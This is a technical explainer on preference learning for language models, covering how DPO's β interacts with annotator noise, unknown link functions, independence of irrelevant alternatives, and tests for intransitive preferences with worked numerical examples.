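The higher-utility response is chosen with 73% probability when the utility gap is 1 and T is 1, when the gap is 2 and T is 2, and when the gap is 10 and T is 10. The data therefore identify only the ratio of the gap to T.

Analysts get around this by setting T to 1, as in all the examples so far. Each shock then has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.6. The SAS manual *The BCHOICE Procedure*, which draws on Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, explains that a fitted coefficient measures the effect of a variable relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. Setting the variance to 1 instead would divide the coefficients by about 1.3 and leave the predictions unchanged.

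T is a real feature of how people choose, even though we can't identify it from their choices. EPFL's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides, warns that "not identifiable" doesn't mean "not existing". Annotators choose more randomly when they are tired or their instructions are vague. As T grows, every choice between two responses approaches a coin flip, and as T shrinks towards zero, the probability of picking the better one approaches 1.

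### The joint role of β and T

With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, DPO makes each implicit reward gap equal to the log-odds of the choice, which is the gap in utility v divided by T. The trained policy's probability for each response is therefore proportional to the reference probability times exp(v/(βT)), so β and T affect the policy only through their product.

If responses a, b and c have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β and T are both 1, the policy is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). If the annotators become noisier and T rises to 2, they choose a over b 62% of the time instead of 73%, and a over c 73% instead of 88%. The policy becomes (0.506, 0.307, 0.186), the same as if T had stayed at 1 and the developer had doubled β.

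Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes the same point using the original objective. Suppose a developer knows how much utility to subtract for each unit of divergence from the reference. To get the optimal policy under that penalty, the developer must set β to the penalty divided by T, so a penalty of 1 and a T of 2 give a β of 0.5. But T cannot be inferred from the choices, so the developer cannot calculate β. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the usual advice to set β higher the more it matters that the policy stays close to the reference. However, the penalty that keeps it close is βT, and the developer controls only β.

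If a second group of annotators wants the same things but chooses less carefully, the same β gives a policy closer to the reference. This happens even with unlimited data, when the estimates are exact, so it is not just a response to the uncertainty that noisy labels add. That uncertainty might justify some extra caution when data are scarce.

### Why the loss can't choose β

It might seem natural to try several values of β and keep the one with the lowest loss. With an unrestricted policy, this can't work. The DPO loss depends on β only through its product with the gap in log(π/π₀) between the two responses, so halving β and doubling every gap leaves the loss unchanged. For the three responses above, with T at 1 and equally frequent comparisons of each pair, the best policies are:

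| β | Policy for a, b, c | Predicted a over b | Predicted a over c | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 73% | 88% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 73% | 88% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 73% | 88% | 0.51 |

These very different policies fit the choices equally well, so developers have to choose β on other grounds. According to *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), standard practice is to tune it for performance on downstream tasks. That is a reasonable way to pick a policy, but the resulting β isn't an estimate of anything about the annotators.

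If the network is restricted, its lowest loss can depend on β. Suppose training can raise the odds of a against b to at most 7.4 times their value under the reference, which is a log-ratio gap of 2. With β at 1, the network can produce the implicit reward gap of 1 that the choices imply. With β at 0.1, the largest implicit gap it can produce is 0.2, and its loss on the pair is 0.65 instead of 0.58. The larger β gives a lower loss here only because the network's log-ratio gap is capped. Some restrictions don't have this effect. The one-parameter policy of Gopalan and colleagues can double all its gaps by doubling θ, so its lowest loss is the same for every β.

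Stopping early also makes β matter, because β affects how fast the policy moves. Write Δ for the log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ has size β · σ(−βΔ), which is β/2 at the start of training. In Kruzhilov's approximation, training effectively stops once this slope falls below some tolerance τ. The gap at that point is

(1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

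If β is at most 2τ, the slope is too small from the start, so the policy stays at the reference. The final gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further.

Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent. The policy barely moved at the smallest values of β. Its divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at a β of 0.002 and 0.54 at a β of 0.01. This may explain why people disagree about what β does. *The Viscosity of Logic* treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences, which reverses the usual reading. β does behave this way when training is very short or slow. The same paper found that two training paths ending at the same β produced measurably different models.

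These values of β are mostly below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Within that range, the optimizer AdamW largely compensates for the smaller slopes, as Kruzhilov acknowledges, but comparing losses is still risky. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov trained one model with a β of 0.01 and another with a β of 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, yet one had diverged about three times as far from the reference as the other. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3, divergence from the reference differed about tenfold.

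Kruzhilov corrects this by dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant so that it starts at zero. For each β, this leaves the best policy unchanged, but β no longer changes the initial step size, and runs that have moved different distances have different losses. T is still unidentified because the new loss uses the same choices.

### Comparing reward gaps from different sources

Suppose experts and crowdworkers judge the same two responses, and both groups value the first 1 unit more than the second. The experts choose carefully, with T at 0.5, and pick the first response 88% of the time. The crowdworkers have T at 1 and pick it 73% of the time. DPO models trained on the two groups' choices have implicit reward gaps of 2 and 1, respectively. The experts' gap is larger only because they choose more consistently, but someone comparing the models might conclude that the experts feel twice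 as strongly.

NYU Stern's *Modeling Heterogeneity*, another set of lecture slides, says that ignoring such differences in scale distorts the coefficients of a logit model. These differences also complicate comparisons between datasets. SHP's small margins in the experiment by Pukdee and colleagues may come from noisier labels rather than from responses that are closer in quality. Similarly, a fixed cutoff that discards every pair with an implicit gap below 0.5 would remove utility gaps below 0.5 from the crowdworkers' data, but only those below 0.25 from the experts' data.

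Comparing two DPO models trained on the same choices is safer, but the analyst has to multiply each model's log-ratios by that model's β. Both models must also have trained long enough for their gaps to stop changing.

Ratios of gaps within one dataset don't have this problem if T is the same throughout, because T cancels. If the gap between a and c is twice the gap between a and b, that is true in any unit. Economists use the same cancellation to express preferences in money, for example by dividing the coefficient on travel time by the coefficient on price. Preference data for language models contain no prices, but length could play a similar role. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an analyst could estimate how many extra words people will tolerate in exchange for one corrected error, and compare that figure between groups.

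Another option is to have both groups judge some of the same pairs. In the example, the log-odds are 2 for the experts and 1 for the crowdworkers, so the crowdworkers' T is twice the experts', assuming that both groups want the same things. Several shared pairs provide a partial check on that assumption, because the ratio should be about the same for each. If it varies widely, the groups probably have different tastes, or their noise differs from pair to pair. (When noise can differ between pairs, the problem gets harder. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that reward and attention are observationally equivalent without further restrictions.)

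Ratings of how strongly people prefer a response could in principle determine the unit of reward. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a model in which each comparison has a score of (reward gap − margin)/T, where the analyst knows the margin in reward units. If the same two responses appear once with a margin of 1 and once with a margin of 2, their scores differ by 1/T, which gives T.

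For a single prompt, Khorasani and colleagues prove that the margins determine T exactly when they cannot be written as differences between numbers assigned to the responses, one number each. Margins of 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c can be written this way, by assigning 2 to a, 1 to b and 0 to c. The rewards can then offset the margins, so T stays undetermined. If the last margin is 3 instead, no such numbers exist, and the three scores determine T.

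One pair per prompt is never enough, and most of the prompts in their training data have only one. The theorem also takes the scores as given, while real data contain only choices and ratings. Someone has to set the unit by deciding that "slightly better" is worth 1 and "better" is worth 2. Khorasani and colleagues estimate a scale for each prompt with a small network that shares information across prompts, but they don't claim that it measures annotator noise. With a reward model as the judge, their best method beat DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts. That method combines the scale with margins and a length correction, so the result doesn't show how much the scale contributes.

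### An unknown link function

Setting T to 1 fixes the unit of reward only if the link function is logistic, because the logistic curve converts choice probabilities into reward differences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that logit noise reveals how large these differences are, and that many other kinds of noise would not. Noiseless choices would reveal only the order of the rewards.

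Suppose half the annotators favor the response they see first by 1.5 reward units, and the other half favor the one they see second by the same amount. Their choices are otherwise quite consistent, with T at 0.25. Together, they choose a response that is 1 unit better 56% of the time and one that is 2 units better 94% of the time. The logit formula converts these shares into gaps of 0.24 and 2.76. The second gap therefore looks more than eleven times as large as the first, although it is only twice as large.

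This affects the policy too. For example, two prompts might each have two responses, with a reward gap of 1 for the first prompt and 2 for the second. With a uniform reference and β at 1, the optimal policy produces the better response 73% of the time for the first prompt and 88% for the second. A policy trained with DPO on these annotators' choices produces it 56% and 94% of the time. Changing β would widen or narrow both gaps together, so it can't correct both.

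Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, therefore leaves the link function unspecified. The optimal policy's log-ratio gap between two responses equals their reward gap divided by β. If people choose according to some unknown increasing function of the reward gap, they also choose according to some unknown increasing function Ψ of the log-ratio gap:

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = Ψ( log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] ).

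Ψ absorbs both β and T. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and responses affect the choice only through one number, the index. They have studied such models since the 1980s, mostly to estimate a few coefficients. Kallus uses one to find a policy, which may be a language model.

### Why three responses help

If every prompt had only two possible responses and Ψ were left free, we could tell from choices which gaps are larger than others, but not by how much. An analyst could replace each gap u with u³ and adjust Ψ to match without changing the choice probabilities.

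With three responses, the gaps have to add up. The gap between a and c is the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. If m is a function that transforms the gaps without changing the choice probabilities, the transformed gaps have to add up as well, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

Cubing the gaps fails this test because gaps of 1, 1 and 2 become 1, 1 and 8, which no longer add up. The condition is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions multiply every gap by a constant. The choices therefore identify the log-ratios up to one common scale and a separate shift for each prompt, and the shifts don't affect the policy.

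A single triple wouldn't be enough, because gaps of 1, 1 and 2 show only that m(2) is twice m(1), and m could still be nonlinear between those points. Kallus's theorem requires prompts whose responses produce gaps across the whole range, including arbitrarily small ones. Annotators don't have to judge three responses to any one prompt, but all three pairs must be possible in the data, as they are when the developer samples both responses at random from the reference policy. With one sampled pair per prompt, the result again depends on the network generalizing across prompts.

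The result also assumes that the optimal policy lies in the class being trained and that one link function applies to every pair. If noise can vary between pairs and the analyst knows only that its median is zero, the analyst can generally learn little more from the choices than which response in each pair is better.

### Three ways to fit the index

Kallus proposes three estimators. One of them, profiled semiparametric preference optimization (PSPO), alternates between finding the increasing link that best fits the current policy's gaps and adjusting the policy with that link held fixed. PSPO reaches the right policy with unlimited data, but the fitted link is a step function, which makes the policy hard to optimize.

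The orthogonalized version, OSPO, estimates the link as a smooth curve by averaging the choices on pairs whose current gaps are similar. It is designed so that small errors in the curve affect the policy only in proportion to their square. However, it can't distinguish a policy from its mirror image, because a flexible curve can slope downwards as easily as upwards. The developer checks afterwards whether larger gaps go with more wins and reverses the sign if they don't.

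The ranking version, RSPO, does not estimate the link. If the link is increasing, pairs in which people chose the first response should tend to have larger gaps than pairs in which they chose the second. RSPO looks for the policy that gets this ordering right most often. In practice, Kallus uses a smooth substitute that closely resembles DPO but applies the logistic loss to the sum of two chosen-minus-rejected gaps from different comparisons, rather than to a single gap.

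Kallus proves faster convergence for OSPO than for RSPO. Under one set of assumptions, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many choices with OSPO and about 4,096 times as many with RSPO. These worst-case guarantees assume exact optimization, which no one can carry out on a language model.

### A divergence budget

The common scale of the log-ratios is still unknown. To set it, Kallus replaces β with a budget, a fixed average divergence between the policy and the reference. After training, the developer multiplies all the learned log-ratios by one factor, adjusted until the policy's average divergence from the reference equals the budget. This requires sample prompts but no further labels.

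In the example with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) has a divergence of 0.27 from the uniform reference. With β = 1, noisier annotators (T = 2) led to a policy with a divergence of only 0.08. Under a divergence budget of 0.27, the developer would double the log-ratios from the noisier data and get (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) again, so T would no longer affect the policy.

The developer still chooses the budget, but a given budget means the same thing for any group of annotators. Using a budget also handles early stopping, because the developer measures how far the policy has moved instead of inferring it from β.

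One drawback is that the policy uses the whole budget however little people care. Utilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would also produce the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), whereas a fixed penalty per unit of divergence, measured in utility, would keep the policy almost at the reference. Choices alone can't distinguish near-indifference from noise, so a developer who suspects that people barely care needs other evidence before choosing a large budget.

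Applying the factor to a language model requires an approximation. For each next token, the developer computes a weighted sum of the two models' scores, weighting the trained model's by the factor and the reference model's by one minus the factor, and samples from the result. This ignores how the rest of the response might continue, so it works well only when the two models are close.

### Experiments with other link functions

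Kallus first tested the estimators on a simulated problem with ten possible responses, 1,000 choices and a budget of 0.2. The choices followed the link from the example above, and the lean towards one position varied from 0 to 1.5. At 0 the link is logistic, and all the methods did well. As the lean grew, DPO got worse, and so did RSPO, whose smooth substitute uses a logistic loss. PSPO was less accurate but nearly unaffected by the lean, and OSPO consistently did best.

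The language model experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that Kallus first fine-tuned on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples. For each of 5,000 prompts, the model wrote two responses of up to 128 tokens, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B scored them. Kallus rescaled the score differences to a standard deviation of 1 and used them to simulate choices. Training took 100 steps of four choices each. Evaluation used 64 prompts, a budget of 0.5 and four repetitions.

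The methods performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO's average reward fell as the link moved away from it. The new methods' reward fell less, but here RSPO was the most stable, while OSPO and PSPO were noisy. Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively. The link also distorted reward gaps less than in the first experiment. With a lean of 1.5, gaps of 1 and 2 give choice probabilities of 65% and 80%, which the logit formula converts into gaps of 0.62 and 1.37, a ratio of 2.2 compared with the true ratio of 2.

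Both experiments used simulated choices, so they show what happens if the link is wrong but not how wrong it is for real annotators. Logit and probit fits are usually similar, which suggests that mild departures from the assumed link do little harm. A strong habit, such as favouring one position, is more worrying, and developers can test for it by showing the same pair in both orders.

### Whether DPO needs a choice model

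*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of this requires a particular model of human choice. The paper splits the DPO loss into two steps. A link function first turns the gap between two responses into a predicted probability, and a scoring rule then penalizes that prediction. A scoring rule is strictly proper if predicting the true probability is the only way to minimize the average penalty.

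Zhou and colleagues prove that for any strictly increasing loss and any strictly increasing link, some strictly proper scoring rule makes the two steps combine to give that loss. The DPO loss is therefore compatible with a normal link as well as a logistic one. They conclude that researchers needn't use the logit model to justify a new loss. Their theory also permits non-convex losses and covers popular additions to DPO, such as margins and length normalization. In a small test on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a non-convex loss won 54.5%, 53% and 44.6% of comparisons against a standard exponential loss at three settings.

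The theorem is useful to someone designing a loss, but it doesn't guarantee that training recovers the reward gaps under every link. DPO uses the same penalty curve for both outcomes, with the sign of the gap reversed, while the scoring rule that the theorem constructs may need a different curve for each outcome.

Suppose people choose according to the normal link, and two pairs have reward gaps of 1 and 2. People pick the better response 84% of the time in the first pair and 98% in the second. DPO still fits the log-odds, so its implicit gaps are 1.67 and 3.76. The order is right, but the second gap is 2.25 times the first instead of twice. Changing the unit can't correct that. An error of this size may not matter to a developer who judges the policy by its output, but it matters more to someone who wants to measure how much better one response is than another using implicit rewards.

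Zhou and colleagues keep part of the choice model. Like Kallus, they assume that each response has a single score and that the probability of choosing one response over another increases with the difference between their scores.

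## Testing whether one score per response fits

People's choices can contradict the assumption that each response has a single score, and a developer with the right data can check whether they do.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Write P(a | S) for the probability that someone picks a from a menu S. A choice model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) if, for any two menus S and S′ that both contain a and b,

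P(a | S) / P(b | S) = P(a | S′) / P(b | S′).

The logit model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because the probabilities of choosing a and b have the same denominator. It cancels in their ratio, leaving exp(v(a) − v(b)), which doesn't depend on the other options in the menu. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, note that no other random utility model satisfies IIA.

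In the standard counterexample, commuters are as likely to drive as to take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If all three options have the same utility, the logit model gives each a probability of one third, so the share of commuters who drive falls from 50% to 33%. In reality, about half would still drive and the rest would split between the buses. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues trace the problem to a 1960 book review by the economist Gérard Debreu.

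*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for text. A chatbot guesses someone's favourite pet, and half of all people prefer dogs, so half choose "dog" when the options are "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" as a third option shouldn't change that, but a logit model with equal rewards again predicts that only one third will choose "dog". Near-duplicates like this are common in language because almost any response can be reworded without changing what people think of it.

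### A reward model trained on menus of four

Xu, Dong and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how near-duplicates can reverse the order of fitted rewards. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of response, 40% like another kind, and everyone is indifferent between responses of the kind they like. A menu contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The popular responses split their supporters and get 30% each, while the unpopular one gets 40%. A logit model fitted to these shares gives the unpopular response a reward 0.29 higher than either popular one. With one response of each kind on the menu, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the popular response's reward would be 0.41 higher.

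They then trained reward models based on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. Every query used the same prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of queries, regardless of how many GPT-4 answers the query offered.

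A reward model trained on 800 queries, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, picked the preferred answer in about 70% of 1,000 new pairs. Another model, trained on 800 queries that each had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, was right less than half the time. The three detailed GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, so the short GPT-3.5 answer, with 30%, looked better than any of them.

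DPO failed in the same way in their simulations. By their formula, if the reference policy produces the popular kind of response 80% of the time and each menu has four responses, the fitted reward is higher for the unpopular kind whenever the popular kind has less than about 66% support. A better reference policy makes this worse, because more of the good responses then compete with one another.

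Xu, Dong and colleagues suggest that turning each menu choice into several pairs, with the chosen response beating each of the others, might be more robust. But this would repeat the error in their thought experiment. The unpopular response beats each popular one in 40% of menus and loses to it in 30%, so it wins 57% of the pairs between them. Full rankings would work better, because 60% of people would rank both popular responses above the unpopular one.

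### Why pairs hide the problem

When a popular response is paired with an unpopular one, it does not split its support with a near-duplicate. It gets its full 60%, and the fitted reward has the right sign. Ordinary preference data contain only choices between two responses, so this failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) caused few problems in standard practice.

For the same reason, pairwise choices may not reveal the failure. People split 50–50 between any two of "dog", "cat" and "feline", and three equal rewards fit these choices perfectly. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a general version of this for the correlated probit model, in which the random shocks are normally distributed and similar options can have similar shocks. For any such model with three or more options, infinitely many other correlated probit models imply the same choice probabilities for every pair.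 For example, if all the average utilities are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. A developer who uses rewards fitted to pairs to predict which of four drafts a user will pick could therefore be badly wrong, with no sign of the problem in the training data.

DPO also benefits from measuring each response against the reference policy. Xu, Dong and colleagues contrast DPO with inclusive learning, a method that treats the log-probability of a response as its reward. Suppose there are 10 possible popular responses and 100 unpopular ones, and people choose a popular response over an unpopular one 60% of the time. Setting aside its penalty term, inclusive learning makes each popular response 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one, so the popular responses together get 13% of the probability. DPO gives them 60%, however many ways there are to phrase either kind, if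 β is 1 and the reference policy produces each kind half the time. Xu, Dong and colleagues expect inclusive learning to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

### The triangle sum

Pairs do show a different consequence of having one score per response. Write L(a, b) for the log-odds of choosing a over b. Under the logit model, L(a, b) is the reward of a minus the reward of b, so going around any three responses cancels every reward:

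L(a, b) + L(b, c) + L(c, a) = 0.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the converse in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If this triangle sum is zero for every triple, we can fix any response y₀ and give each response y the reward L(y, y₀). The differences between these rewards then reproduce all the log-odds.

Suppose people choose a over b, b over c and a over c, each with probability 0.70. Their preferences have a consistent order, but each log-odds is 0.85, so the triangle sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85. Given the first two probabilities, the logit model requires a to beat c with probability 0.845. If the data compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting logit model gives probabilities of 0.64 for a over b, 0.64 for b over c and 0.76 for a over c, instead of 0.70 for each.

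Changing the link function can't make one score per response fit these choices. The score gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c, which are both positive, so any strictly increasing link would predict that people choose a over c more often than a over b. A mixed population could produce these choices, for instance if 70% of people rank the responses a, b, c and 30% rank them c, b, a.

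A non-zero triangle sum doesn't always rule out a single score per response. Under the normal link, as in the earlier example, reward gaps of 1 and 2 give log-odds of 1.67 and 3.76. If a is 1 unit above b and b is 1 unit above c, the triangle sum is 1.67 + 1.67 − 3.76 = −0.42, even though one score per response describes the choices exactly. An analyst can test for this by converting the choice probabilities with another link and checking whether the sums are zero. If people favour a over b and b over c, but choose a over c less often than they choose a over b or b over c, one score per response can't fit the choices under any link.

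### What DPO returns when no score fits

Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases the logistic loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The average is over the pairs in the data, so a pair that annotators compare twice as often counts twice as much. With an unrestricted policy, DPO therefore returns the closest logit model, and which model is closest depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

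For the three responses with choice probabilities of 0.70, the effect looks like this:

| Share of comparisons (a–b, b–c, a–c) | Predicted a over b | Predicted b over c | Predicted a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 68% | 68% | 81% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 61% | 61% | 71% |

The order is the same in each row, so the mix of pairs doesn't matter to someone who only wants a ranking. With a cycle, even the order depends on the mix. Suppose people choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each 70% of the time. If all the pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the responses equal rewards and leaves the policy at the reference. If 80% of the comparisons are between a and b, with 10% for each of the other pairs, the fitted order is a, c, b. The model then predicts that people will choose a over c 58% of the time, but they do so only 30% of the time. Collecting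 mostly b–c comparisons would put b first, and mostly c–a would put c first.

Pooled choices can form a cycle even if no individual has cyclic preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three annotators each have a consistent ranking, but their pooled choices form a cycle of two-to-one majorities.

The fit can also get the winner wrong without a cycle. In an example from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But with equal numbers of comparisons, the logit fit puts red first and predicts that 58% of people will choose it over blue, when only 40% do. Red gains so much from its unanimous wins over green that it overtakes blue. Without green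 in the dataset, blue would come first. (Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this a failure of IIA too, but they mean the version from voting theory, in which a group's choice between two options mustn't depend on how its members rank a third.)

Near-duplicates can therefore distort rewards even when annotators see only pairs. If a dataset contains many rewordings of one answer, more of its comparisons involve that answer. This changes the fit unless the logit model holds exactly and the data are plentiful. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested this with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three kinds of annotators with different interests in food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original dataset gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions,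 descriptions about art had the highest average.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. A response and its near-copy roughly split the weight the original would have had alone, and in the Paris experiment the average rewards barely changed when copies were added. The method needs a way to measure the distance between texts. The experiment used one prompt with simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

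### What a larger network can repair

Wills and colleagues measure how badly the logit model fails with the triangle-curl, I, which is the average squared triangle sum over three responses drawn independently for the same prompt. They relate I to the excess loss, which is how much the best available score model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that assigns every choice its true probability.

To get the upper bound, first give each response a score equal to its average log-odds against a randomly drawn response. The differences between these scores are as close to the true log-odds as score differences can be, in the least-squares sense. Let E be the average squared error with which the network can reproduce those differences. Then

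excess loss ≤ E/8 + I/24.

For the networks that Wills and colleagues study, E approaches zero as the network gets wider and deeper, but I doesn't change, because it depends on people's preferences and on which responses are sampled. They also prove a lower bound. If all the true and predicted choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

excess loss ≥ δ² · I/6.

In the example with three probabilities of 0.70 and equally likely responses, I is about 0.16, including triples that repeat a response, whose triangle sums are zero. The upper bound for a network that can express any scores is 0.0066, and the actual excess is 0.0056. If the network's predictions stay between 20% and 80%, the lower bound is 0.0011. The upper bound is 1/(4δ²) times the lower bound, which is about 6 times here but would be 2,500 times if some probabilities were as low as 1%. The lower bound is very weak for data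 with many lopsided pairs.

A larger network can fix the failure in Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example, but it can't remove a non-zero triangle sum. More data of the same kind can't remove it either, because more data only reduces the estimation error that Wills and colleagues add to the bound as a separate term.

How much the single-score restriction matters in practice depends on what the developer wants from the model. One measure is accuracy, meaning how often the policy raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other one's. Wills and colleagues prove that the loss in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For the consistent order with probabilities of 0.70, no accuracy is lost, because the fitted model still ranks every pair correctly. For the cycle with equal comparisons, the fitted model predicts a tie for every pair and scores 50%,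 while a predictor without the restriction would score 70%.

### Running the test

To compute a triangle sum, a developer needs repeated judgments of all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. Datasets with one pair per prompt contain no triangles, so a developer can't use them to test whether one score per response fits without also assuming limits on how rewards vary across prompts.

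The sum is also noisy. In the 0.70 example, with 100 judgments of each pair, the estimate would be 0.85 with a 95% interval of about ±0.74. With 20 judgments of each pair, the interval would be ±1.66, which includes zero. A developer could average the squared sums over many triples, but would have to subtract the part due to sampling, which is about 0.14 per triple even with 100 judgments of each pair. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of triangle-curl to future work.

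Counting cycles takes only one judgment per pair, but finding some doesn't rule out one score per response, because the logit model predicts cycles too. If three responses are equally good, independent choices form a cycle 25% of the time, and even rewards of 2, 1 and 0 produce one 13% of the time.

The direction of the cycles is more informative. When the triangle sum is zero, the product of the probabilities of a over b, b over c and c over a equals the product for the three opposite choices, so the two cycles are equally likely. In the 0.70 example, one cycle occurs 14.7% of the time and the other 6.3%. A developer with one judgment per pair but many prompts could label the responses a, b and c in advance, for instance from longest to shortest, and compare the number of cycles in each direction. If the judgments are independent, a clear imbalance contradicts the logit model. Equal numbers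 would support the model less strongly, because deviations on different prompts can cancel.

Testing IIA across longer menus is much harder. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives. Testing for a specific failure is more practical, for example by adding a reworded response to half the menus and checking whether the odds between the other responses change.

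Some datasets pass the triangle test by construction. Pukdee and colleagues show that the logit model always fits if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, as when a developer takes every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. The fitted reward is then the log of how many times more often the strong model writes a response than the weak one. This reward can be a useful training signal, but nobody compared the responses, so the good fit isn't evidence about human preferences.

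### Measured intransitivity

Most recent measurements concern language models acting as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges to compare three models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% in every case, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. The judges' tendency to favour one position explained only part of the intransitivity.

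Xu, Ruis and colleagues also ran a version of the triangle test. For each pair, they used the logit formula to predict the judge's preference from the other two pairs, and measured how far the actual preference was from the prediction. The gap was about twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4-Turbo.

These failures largely averaged out across instructions. The overall win rates among 20 models, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, contained no cycles. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the pairings, instead of comparing every model with one baseline, raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. This suggests that a logit model can summarize choices well even when they don't quite follow it.

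*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2% for GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, a dataset of chatbot responses. GPT-4o was less intransitive than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But when judges reasoned step by step before comparing responses, they became both more accurate and more intransitive, so a lower rate doesn't always mean better judgments.

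*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a measure of consistency that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised for human judges. The measure is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. With many items, this is about 1 minus four times the share of triples that are cyclic, so random choices score about 0. An analyst who hasn't compared every pair can estimate it from the triples that have all three comparisons.

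A judge that invents a new random ranking for each run and sticks to it throughout would score a perfect 1, so a high score doesn't show that a judge has stable preferences. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measure how similar the rankings are between runs. On cases from homelessness services and emergency departments, a Llama model was the most consistent within runs, while a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings across runs.

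There is much less evidence about human annotators. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, and preference datasets usually have only one pair per prompt, which can't reveal a cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models and their training data, assumes that human preferences are often intransitive and treats the logit model as a smooth approximation. When labels form a cycle that contradicts a reward model trained on trusted data, the developers correct those labels or give them less weight.

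The full curation process, which combines human and AI judgments, agreed with human checks on 93% of objective cases and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. This suggests that many of the original labels were mistakes. However, the reward model that guides the corrections gives each response a single score, so small triangle sums in the cleaned data don't show that people's own choices fit one score per response.

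### Models that relax IIA

Economists often deal with similar options by using the nested logit model. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) describes it as a two-stage choice, first of a group of similar options, called a nest, and then of an option within it. Each nest has a weight of

( sum of exp(v(i)/λ) over the options i in the nest )^λ,

and people choose a nest in proportion to its weight. Within the nest, they choose each option in proportion to exp(v(i)/λ). The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means that the options in the nest are closer substitutes.

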